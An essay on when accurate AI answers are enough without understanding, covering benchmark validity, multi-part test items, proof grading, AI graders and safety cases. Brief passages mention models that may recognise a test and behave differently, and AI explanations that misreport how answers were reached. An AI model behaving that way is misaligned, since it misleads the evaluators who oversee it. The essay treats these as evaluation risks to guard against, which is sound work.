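Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of patients without asthma and 20 per cent of those with it would die on an ordinary ward, but that the hospital gives patients with asthma intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5 per cent. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a death rate of 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 10 per cent for the others. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will start with the patients who have asthma, and at least 20 per cent of them will die. More testing on the hospital's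 old records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records had intensive care too.

In Pearl's terms, the hospital needs a prediction about doing, but the model's predictions are only about seeing. Bubeck could reply that the hospital has measured the wrong result and should run a trial in which it sends some low-risk patients home. Doctors accepted lithium and anaesthesia because of what happened when they used them, and a trial would reveal the mistake about asthma. But patients might die in the trial, and a doctor could have found the same mistake by asking why asthma seemed to help.

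The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern in the neural network, but they decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find by reading it. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives. It had learned the same asthma pattern, and a similar one for patients with a history of chest pain.

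### Does trust bring understanding back?

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who have to decide whether to trust an AI can't avoid asking what it understands. They call this the reintroduction argument, and their example is a doctor whose AI model suggests a surprising diagnosis for a puzzling patient.

1. The doctor knows that the model scored 95 per cent on a medical benchmark. But a model can get such a score by using shortcuts, which may not work for this patient.
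2. She could look at how the model has done with similar patients. But which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, and that is what she is trying to find out.
3. She therefore has to ask what the model's past successes depended on, and whether the same thing is at work now.
4. She might ask whether its answers follow the causes of the disease, survive changes that shouldn't matter, fit with its other answers, or come from a general rule. Philosophers have used each of these to define understanding, so she has brought the concept back even if she avoids the word.

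Reliabilists also face the doctor's second difficulty, which they call the generality problem. The same diagnosis can be described as coming from an AI model, from this model used on adults, or from this model used on adults with rare diseases. The process may be right 95 per cent of the time under the first description and 60 per cent under the last, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which figure to use.

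An experiment with film reviews shows the difficulty. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, and swapping one name for another often reversed its classification. Its past accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well it would classify reviews of films with unfamiliar actors, and nobody could have known this without finding out what it relied on.

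The argument has limits, though. Nobody needs to know how Claude found the Riemann proof to trust it, because programs have checked the proof. People did have to ask what makes those programs reliable, but they could answer that because people designed them.

The argument also doesn't apply well to someone who cares only about averages. If a machine correctly sorts 950 out of 1,000 letters picked at random from a large pile, it will probably sort about 95 per cent of the rest correctly, however it works. An average helps the doctor less because she has one unusual patient. Even the post office can rely on the figure only as long as the letters stay much the same.

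The conclusion also goes slightly too far. The argument shows that the user needs to understand something about the system, but not that the system understands its subject. Before trusting a thermometer on a sunny wall, we ask what its readings depend on, but we don't think it understands the weather. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that diagnosis is much more complicated than measuring temperature, and that a model whose success depends on tracking how diseases cause symptoms has much of what we value in a doctor's understanding. That is reasonable, but a hospital could accept their practical advice without deciding whether to call this understanding.

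### What decides the matter

We can work out when accuracy is enough by comparing the cost of errors with the cost of checking. Suppose a new answer is right with probability *p* and that acting on a wrong one costs *c*. If we accept the answer unchecked, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*) × *c*.

Now suppose that a check costs *k* and catches a share *s* of the errors, and that an error costs nothing more once we catch it. The expected loss becomes

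*k* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*) × *c*.

A check is worth making when its cost, *k*, is less than *s* × (1 − *p*) × *c*, where *s* is the share of errors it catches, *p* is the probability that the answer is right, and *c* is the cost of an error. For example, if *p* is 0.95 and an error costs 100, the expected loss without a check is 5. A check that catches 90 per cent of errors reduces this to 0.5 plus the cost of the check. If *p* is really 0.6, the expected loss without a check is 40.

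A benchmark gives the right value of *p* only if the new cases are like the tested ones and using the answers doesn't change the things they describe. So whether right answers are enough depends on four questions.

| | Can we check each answer independently? | Are new cases like the tested ones? | Does acting on the answer change the situation? | What does an error cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes, easily | Yes | No | Usually little |
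| Proof in Lean | Yes, with a program | Doesn't matter | No | A lot, but errors are very unlikely |
| Protein structure | Yes, but slowly | Often | No | Wasted laboratory work |
| Hurricane's path | Only afterwards | Usually | No | Possibly many lives |
| Pneumonia risk | Only afterwards | Not once doctors use it | Yes | A life |
| Puzzling diagnosis | Sometimes | Hard to tell | Often | Possibly a life |

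If we can check an answer easily and thoroughly, the other questions matter much less, which is why we can trust a proof however the model found it. Without such a check, we need good answers to both the second and third questions, unless errors would do little harm.

Right answers can be enough in hurricane forecasting, even though errors can do serious harm. Evacuating a city doesn't change the storm's path, and forecasters can compare many past forecasts with what happened. They have the most reason for caution when a storm is unlike any in the records, and can then compare the AI forecast with one from a physics-based model.

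We can't answer the second and third questions from accuracy alone. The pneumonia model was accurate, and people only recognized that it was unsafe because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Even when right answers are enough, someone usually needs to understand the situation well enough to know that they are.

### Who needs to understand

Often a system doesn't need to understand something as long as its users do. Doctors can't fully explain how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but they know that slightly too much is poisonous and that dehydration can raise its level in the blood, so they test the blood regularly. They manage without a complete explanation because they know the main ways the treatment can go wrong. A doctor using the pneumonia model could also manage without knowing how the network works, but would need to know that it was trained on data from patients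 who had already received treatment.

A system might also understand something that its users don't. Patients rely on medical specialists in much the same way, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that the cases differ because somebody in the community still understands the treatment, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. If only the AI understands, no human can fill that role. We can ask the AI for its reasons, but its explanations often don't reflect how it reached its answer, so for now they are a poor substitute.

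To show what science would lose if nobody understood its results, Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. If the oracle gave us a vaccine, they think we should use it. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, and nobody could continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

They propose that scientists record which findings people have only verified and which they also understand. Each paper would state whether any human can explain its result and whether it relies on earlier unexplained results. Researchers would first try to explain the findings that would do the most damage if they were wrong, or that many other findings depend on. The Riemann hypothesis would be near the top of the list, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it. These theorems no longer need the assumption, but they now rest on a proof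 that nobody can explain.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining a treatment that works takes time away from looking for new ones, and they would allow researchers to put off understanding in an emergency. But if researchers put it off for too long, understanding could become harder to recover, because each generation has to learn the necessary skills. In one experiment they cite, people who used AI while learning a new set of programming tools understood the tools less well and were worse at finding errors, and they saved hardly any time.

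Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. Heidari and Mohseni warn that an AI's proof may have no strategy that any person understands. Mathematicians can safely use such a theorem, but they can't adapt the proof's method to the next problem unless the AI does it for them.

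## Building evaluations that measure more than accuracy

A school could use a written exam on swimming strokes to test whether its pupils can swim. Even if the exam were hard and carefully marked, a pupil with full marks might still be unable to swim. Psychologists would say the exam has poor construct validity, because its scores are weak evidence of the ability it is meant to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), twenty-nine experts read conference papers that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the papers define what the benchmark should measure, but almost half of these definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent give any evidence that the benchmark measures its target, and only 16 per cent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten uses complete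 real-world tasks, and about 41 per cent grade only by checking whether an answer exactly matches a stored one.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a school competition that forbids calculators, so the question writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is then little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, since two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

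Another way to check construct validity is to compare model rankings across benchmarks. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, their rankings should match each other more closely than they match rankings on tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched each other. In a smaller set of benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used an AI grader predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

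Because scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rise together, a developer can't treat a high score on a reasoning benchmark as evidence about reasoning in particular. The correlation doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, since stronger models may simply be better at everything.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question that states only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

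### An item in five parts

An examiner can address these problems by asking more about each answer, as the item below does. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't solve them.

A glass of tap water is full to the brim, and a piece of ice sticks out above the surface. Will the glass overflow when the ice melts?

| Part | What the examiner asks | A reply that earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Will it overflow? | No. |
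| Reason | Why not? | Floating ice pushes aside water that weighs as much as the ice. Melting doesn't change the weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. |
| Change that should leave the answer alone | What about a 5-kilogram block of ice floating in a full bath? | It still won't overflow. |
| Change that should alter the answer | What if the water in the glass is as salty as the sea? | It will overflow slightly. |
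| Failure condition | What have I not told you that could make your first answer wrong? | The ice might be standing on the bottom. It would then push aside less than its own weight of water, and the glass would overflow. |

A 100-cubic-centimetre piece of ice weighs about 92 grams. In fresh water it pushes aside 92 cubic centimetres, which is also the volume of its meltwater. Sea water is about 2.5 per cent denser, so the ice pushes aside only about 90 cubic centimetres of it, and the other 2 cubic centimetres of meltwater spill over.

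Someone who thinks that more ice must mean more water will get the bath case wrong, while someone who has memorised "melting ice never raises the water level" will get the salt water case wrong. The reason given for an answer is harder to mark, because it can be true without explaining the answer. For example, "ice is less dense than water" explains why ice floats but not why the water level stays the same.

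The system has to find the weak point itself when it states a failure condition, whereas in the salt-water question the examiner points it out. The marking scheme should accept any condition that would make the answer wrong and reject vague ones such as "unless something unusual happens".

### Scoring two systems

Suppose two systems each answer 100 such items, and each gets the first part right on 90 of them. System A gets all five parts right on 35 items and system B on 80. We can calculate how often each system's right answers come with a mistake in another part:

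A: (90 − 35) / 90 ≈ 61 per cent

B: (90 − 80) / 90 ≈ 11 per cent

These figures depend partly on which questions the examiner happened to choose. If a share *p* of *n* answers fail, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is about 5 percentage points for A and 3 for B. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 51 to 71 per cent for A and 5 to 18 per cent for B. The ranges are far apart, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the difference. The same calculation for accuracy gives both systems a range of 84 to 96 per cent, and a leaderboard would show them as tied.

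Given the accuracy figure, we can expect about nine right answers in ten from either system, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. The failure rates show that B is much more likely to adjust its answer when conditions change, or to warn us about a condition that would make the answer wrong.

They do not show that A guessed 61 per cent of its answers. If A got each of the other four parts right 79 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, it would get all four right on

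0.79<sup>4</sup> ≈ 39 per cent

of its right answers, which is 35 out of 90. A might therefore have a fairly good but unreliable grasp of every subject, or a complete grasp of some subjects and none of the others. An examiner should publish the score for each part and say whether the mistakes cluster in the same items.

The standard error also leaves out marking mistakes. The answer and the two changes have definite right answers, but a judge has to mark the reason and the failure condition. If the judge wrongly rejects one good reply in twenty, a perfect system would pass both of those parts only 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 90 per cent of the time, and so would seem to fail on about 10 per cent of its right answers. Marking mistakes could therefore account for almost all of B's 11 per cent, but not A's 61 per cent.

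### Benchmarks of scientific understanding

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-level benchmark with some of the same parts. Barman, Caron and colleagues argue that we judge people's understanding by what they can do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

- What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of an electron.
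- Why-questions ask for explanations. Some ask for a comparison, such as why one patient recovered and another didn't.
- What-if questions might ask how a weight on a spring would move if the spring were stiffer, or what would happen if the spring broke.

Barman and colleagues considered using only what-if questions, since anyone who can answer them should also be able to explain. They kept the other levels so that a test could show which level a weaker system had reached. The broken spring is close to a failure condition, but the examiner supplies it, so the question doesn't show whether the system would have thought of it. Their paper is a proposal and reports no model scores. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the idea to technology and argues that different kinds of technological understanding need different sets of what-if questions.

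*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has since tested models on 220 open what-if questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Many different answers could be reasonable, so the researchers grade how the model reaches its answer. The grader, GPT-5.4, breaks each reply into claims and causal links, checks whether the reply supports each link, and scores the whole reply against a list of requirements for that question.

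GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. In every model's weaker replies, the most common fault was mentioning a plausible consequence without explaining how it would come about.

The automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. But the check on causal links tests only whether the reply states a clear connection, not whether the connection is real, so a coherent but false story could score well on that half.

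### Grading the steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. If the pupil does the same with the twos in 12/24, they get 1/4 again, which is wrong. A teacher who marks only final answers will give the first answer full marks and miss the faulty method.

Someone grading a proof looks for a step that fails. One set of instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells an AI grader to find the first wrong or unjustified step, and to accept the proof only if there isn't one.

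In 2025, models looked far worse when they were graded on complete proofs instead of final answers. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the best models often outscored the top 1 per cent of human participants in mathematics competitions. But when experts graded proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, no model in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) scored above 30 per cent, and most scored below 5 per cent. Part of the gap must come from the problems, because the olympiad is harder than competitions that ask only for a number.

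A year later the best systems could write olympiad proofs. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official graders gave a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used stricter grading, giving no points to a proof if any step it depended on was missing, and Claude Fable 5 still solved all six problems. Another AI model checked each proof, and three former medallists reviewed the checks.

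Research problems are harder to grade. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote problems in their own fields and graded the models' proofs. GPT-5.4 solved an estimated 49 per cent of the problems completely and scored 75 per cent on questions with short final answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different sets of problems and the researchers had to estimate some missing grades. The correlation between the two kinds of score on problems that had both is a better guide, and it was only 0.51.

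The mistakes in these proofs were often easy to miss. A typical faulty proof was sound except for one extra assumption that made the problem much easier, or one appeal to a "well-known result" that didn't hold. Step-by-step grading is designed to catch such errors. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven out of ten problems basically right in the second round of First Proof, another set of research problems.

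A proof checker such as Lean can check every step without a human grader. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a set of 53 recent research results for models to prove in Lean. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47 per cent of them and GPT-6.1 Sol 36 per cent, a difference of six proofs that could be due to chance. Sol was ahead, however, on questions with final answers. Lean also doesn't measure whether a model knows which steps matter or can say which assumption the theorem needs.

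### Teaching and follow-up questions

If a system understands something, it should be able to help someone else understand it. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, turned this into a test. An AI teaches a theory to a student, and then a referee questions each of them separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the AI passes.

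Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail because the student is slow, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately. In the ice example, the student might learn about ice in fresh water and then have to say what happens in whisky. Whisky is less dense than water, so the floating ice displaces a larger volume of whisky than its meltwater fills, and the level falls as the ice melts.

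The test also needs a comparison group, such as students who read a textbook page or see only the answer, because students may improve just by thinking about the subject. Asking students whether the explanation helped isn't enough, since GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

How much a lesson helps also depends on the student. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* that a good explanation must take account of what the listener already believes. A system that teaches physics students well may therefore fail with ten-year-olds, and a teaching score means little unless we know who the students were.

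A small experiment in *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that AI systems can be good at solving problems without being good at explaining them. The researchers gave four AI agents 48 hours and a budget of $500 each to write a blog post about mathematical research with AI. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are among the strongest at solving problems, wrote technically strong posts that a general reader couldn't follow. Only Claude Opus wrote a post that was both relevant and insightful, and it still needed editing. Each agent wrote only one post, so the result is more an anecdote than a measurement, and nobody tested what readers learned.

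An oral examiner can go further by choosing each question in response to the last answer, so that a system can't prepare a fixed set of replies. If a system says that ice pushes aside its own weight of water, the examiner might ask about ice in whisky. If it says only that the level "always stays the same", the examiner might ask about ice resting on the bottom.

But candidates who face different questions are hard to compare, and an examiner can give away the answer by the way they ask. A compromise is to write a tree of follow-up questions in advance, with rules for choosing among them. Large benchmarks rarely include anything like this. Mathematicians usually work with models through conversation, but *Beyond Benchmarks* lacks follow-up questions and feedback, which it lists among its limitations.

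### Unreliable graders

Every test that covers more than the final answer needs someone to judge explanations or proofs, and even experts disagree. Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 3. The graders gave the same score 56 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 90 per cent of the time. The scale is coarse, so one point can separate a complete proof from one with a serious gap.

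Expert grading is also slow and expensive, so researchers often use AI graders, which tend to reward the wrong things. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes AI graders that found a fatal error in a proof but still gave it generous partial credit. Human experts were stricter, since a proof with a false premise doesn't establish its conclusion.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that the AI grader ProofGrader sometimes rewarded proofs for looking complete, with the expected sections and technical vocabulary, when the argument didn't work. But it was not lenient overall, as it scored at least 10.8 per cent of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2 per cent more than one point too low.

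AI graders may also share the blind spots of the systems they grade. ProofGrader runs on OpenAI's o3, and it made these large errors on 28.9 per cent of o3's proofs, compared with 23.3 and 16.9 per cent of the other two models' proofs. This could be bias, or o3's proofs could be harder to grade. Schmitt and colleagues found that different models sometimes took the same wrong shortcut independently. A grader inclined to take the same shortcut may accept the proof, and agreement among several AI graders would then give false reassurance.

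Examiners can reduce the problem by asking questions that are easy to grade. The BrokenArXiv benchmark does this well by giving models false statements to prove. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the AI grader only has to classify what the reply claims, without following the mathematics. The grader agreed with a human on 95 of 100 replies, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes.

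The results have also improved. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim to prove a false statement in any of its 168 replies. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and said in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it.

A similar method works for failure conditions. When a system says its answer would be wrong if the ice stood on the bottom, the examiner can check this by working out what would happen in that case. The judge then compares two results instead of deciding whether the reply sounds sensible.

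### Tests that end up in the training data

The puzzle about melting ice is old and popular, so a language model's training data probably contains many copies of the explanation and the salt-water version. Once someone publishes a five-part item, a model can learn all five answers. High scores on published items are therefore weak evidence of understanding, however many parts the items have.

Bean and colleagues note that a benchmark can lose its value even if no question leaks. Developers keep the training methods that raise its score, so over several years their methods come to suit that particular test. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and checking whether models have already seen the rest.

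*Beyond Benchmarks* instead replaces most of its questions, drawing new ones from recent research papers every month and retiring each set after three months. Models can run programs during the test but can't use the internet, where they might find the papers. Scores on sets from before and after a model's release have almost always been similar, which suggests that leaks have had little effect so far. Each monthly set of final-answer questions takes about $100 of AI use and a day of human checking, and the researchers skipped July 2026 because they were short of money.

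Writing fresh five-part items would take more work, because someone has to check that each change has the intended effect. An easier plan is to keep a published set for practice and a small secret set for comparison. If a system gets every part right on 80 per cent of the published items but only 40 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, it has probably memorized much of the published set.

### Failure conditions in safety cases

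A good score doesn't show that a system is safe to use. In fields such as nuclear power and rail transport, engineers show this with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A safety case can also list possible defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, so that the engineers have to answer each one.

Suppose a railway wants to use an AI system to look for cracks in photographs of its track. The safety case claims that the system misses fewer than one dangerous crack in 1,000. As evidence, the engineers report that it found all 3,000 dangerous cracks in a test. If it really missed one in 1,000, the chance of this would be

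0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 5 per cent,

so the test is fairly strong evidence, at least for cracks like the ones in the photographs. A reviewer might raise these defeaters.

| Defeater | Kind | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| In a later trial on the line, the system missed 2 cracks out of 400. | Rebutting | Find out why, and withdraw the claim if the cause could recur. |
| All the test photographs show dry track. | Undercutting | Test the system on wet track, or send human inspectors when it rains. |
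| The system saw some of the photographs in training. | Undercutting | Repeat the test with new photographs. |
| The engineers used an older version of the system to find the cracks for the test. | Undercutting | Have people search some of the track by hand. |

The last defeater is easy to overlook. If both versions miss the same kind of crack, the test would contain no cracks of that kind, and a perfect score would give no information about them. An AI grader that shares the errors of the system it grades causes the same problem.

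Sending inspectors out in the rain narrows the claim to dry track without showing that the system works on wet track. The narrower claim may be all the railway needs, but the safety case must also specify who decides when the track is too wet. Reviewers can't judge the system's safety by counting good answers, because even if three out of four defeaters are answered, the remaining one might be enough to defeat the whole claim.

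Five-part items can help people list a system's failure conditions. If the system fails to change its answer when a condition changes, that condition belongs on the list until someone fixes the problem or keeps the system away from such cases. Failure conditions that the system itself names are worth adding, but its developers can't rely on them alone. For a language model, the list should also include leaked test questions, lenient graders, and the possibility that the model recognises a test and behaves differently.

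People will still miss some defeaters, as most readers miss the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof. So the railway can have inspectors check a few randomly chosen stretches of track every week, including stretches the system has passed. They may then find a kind of crack that nobody thought to list.
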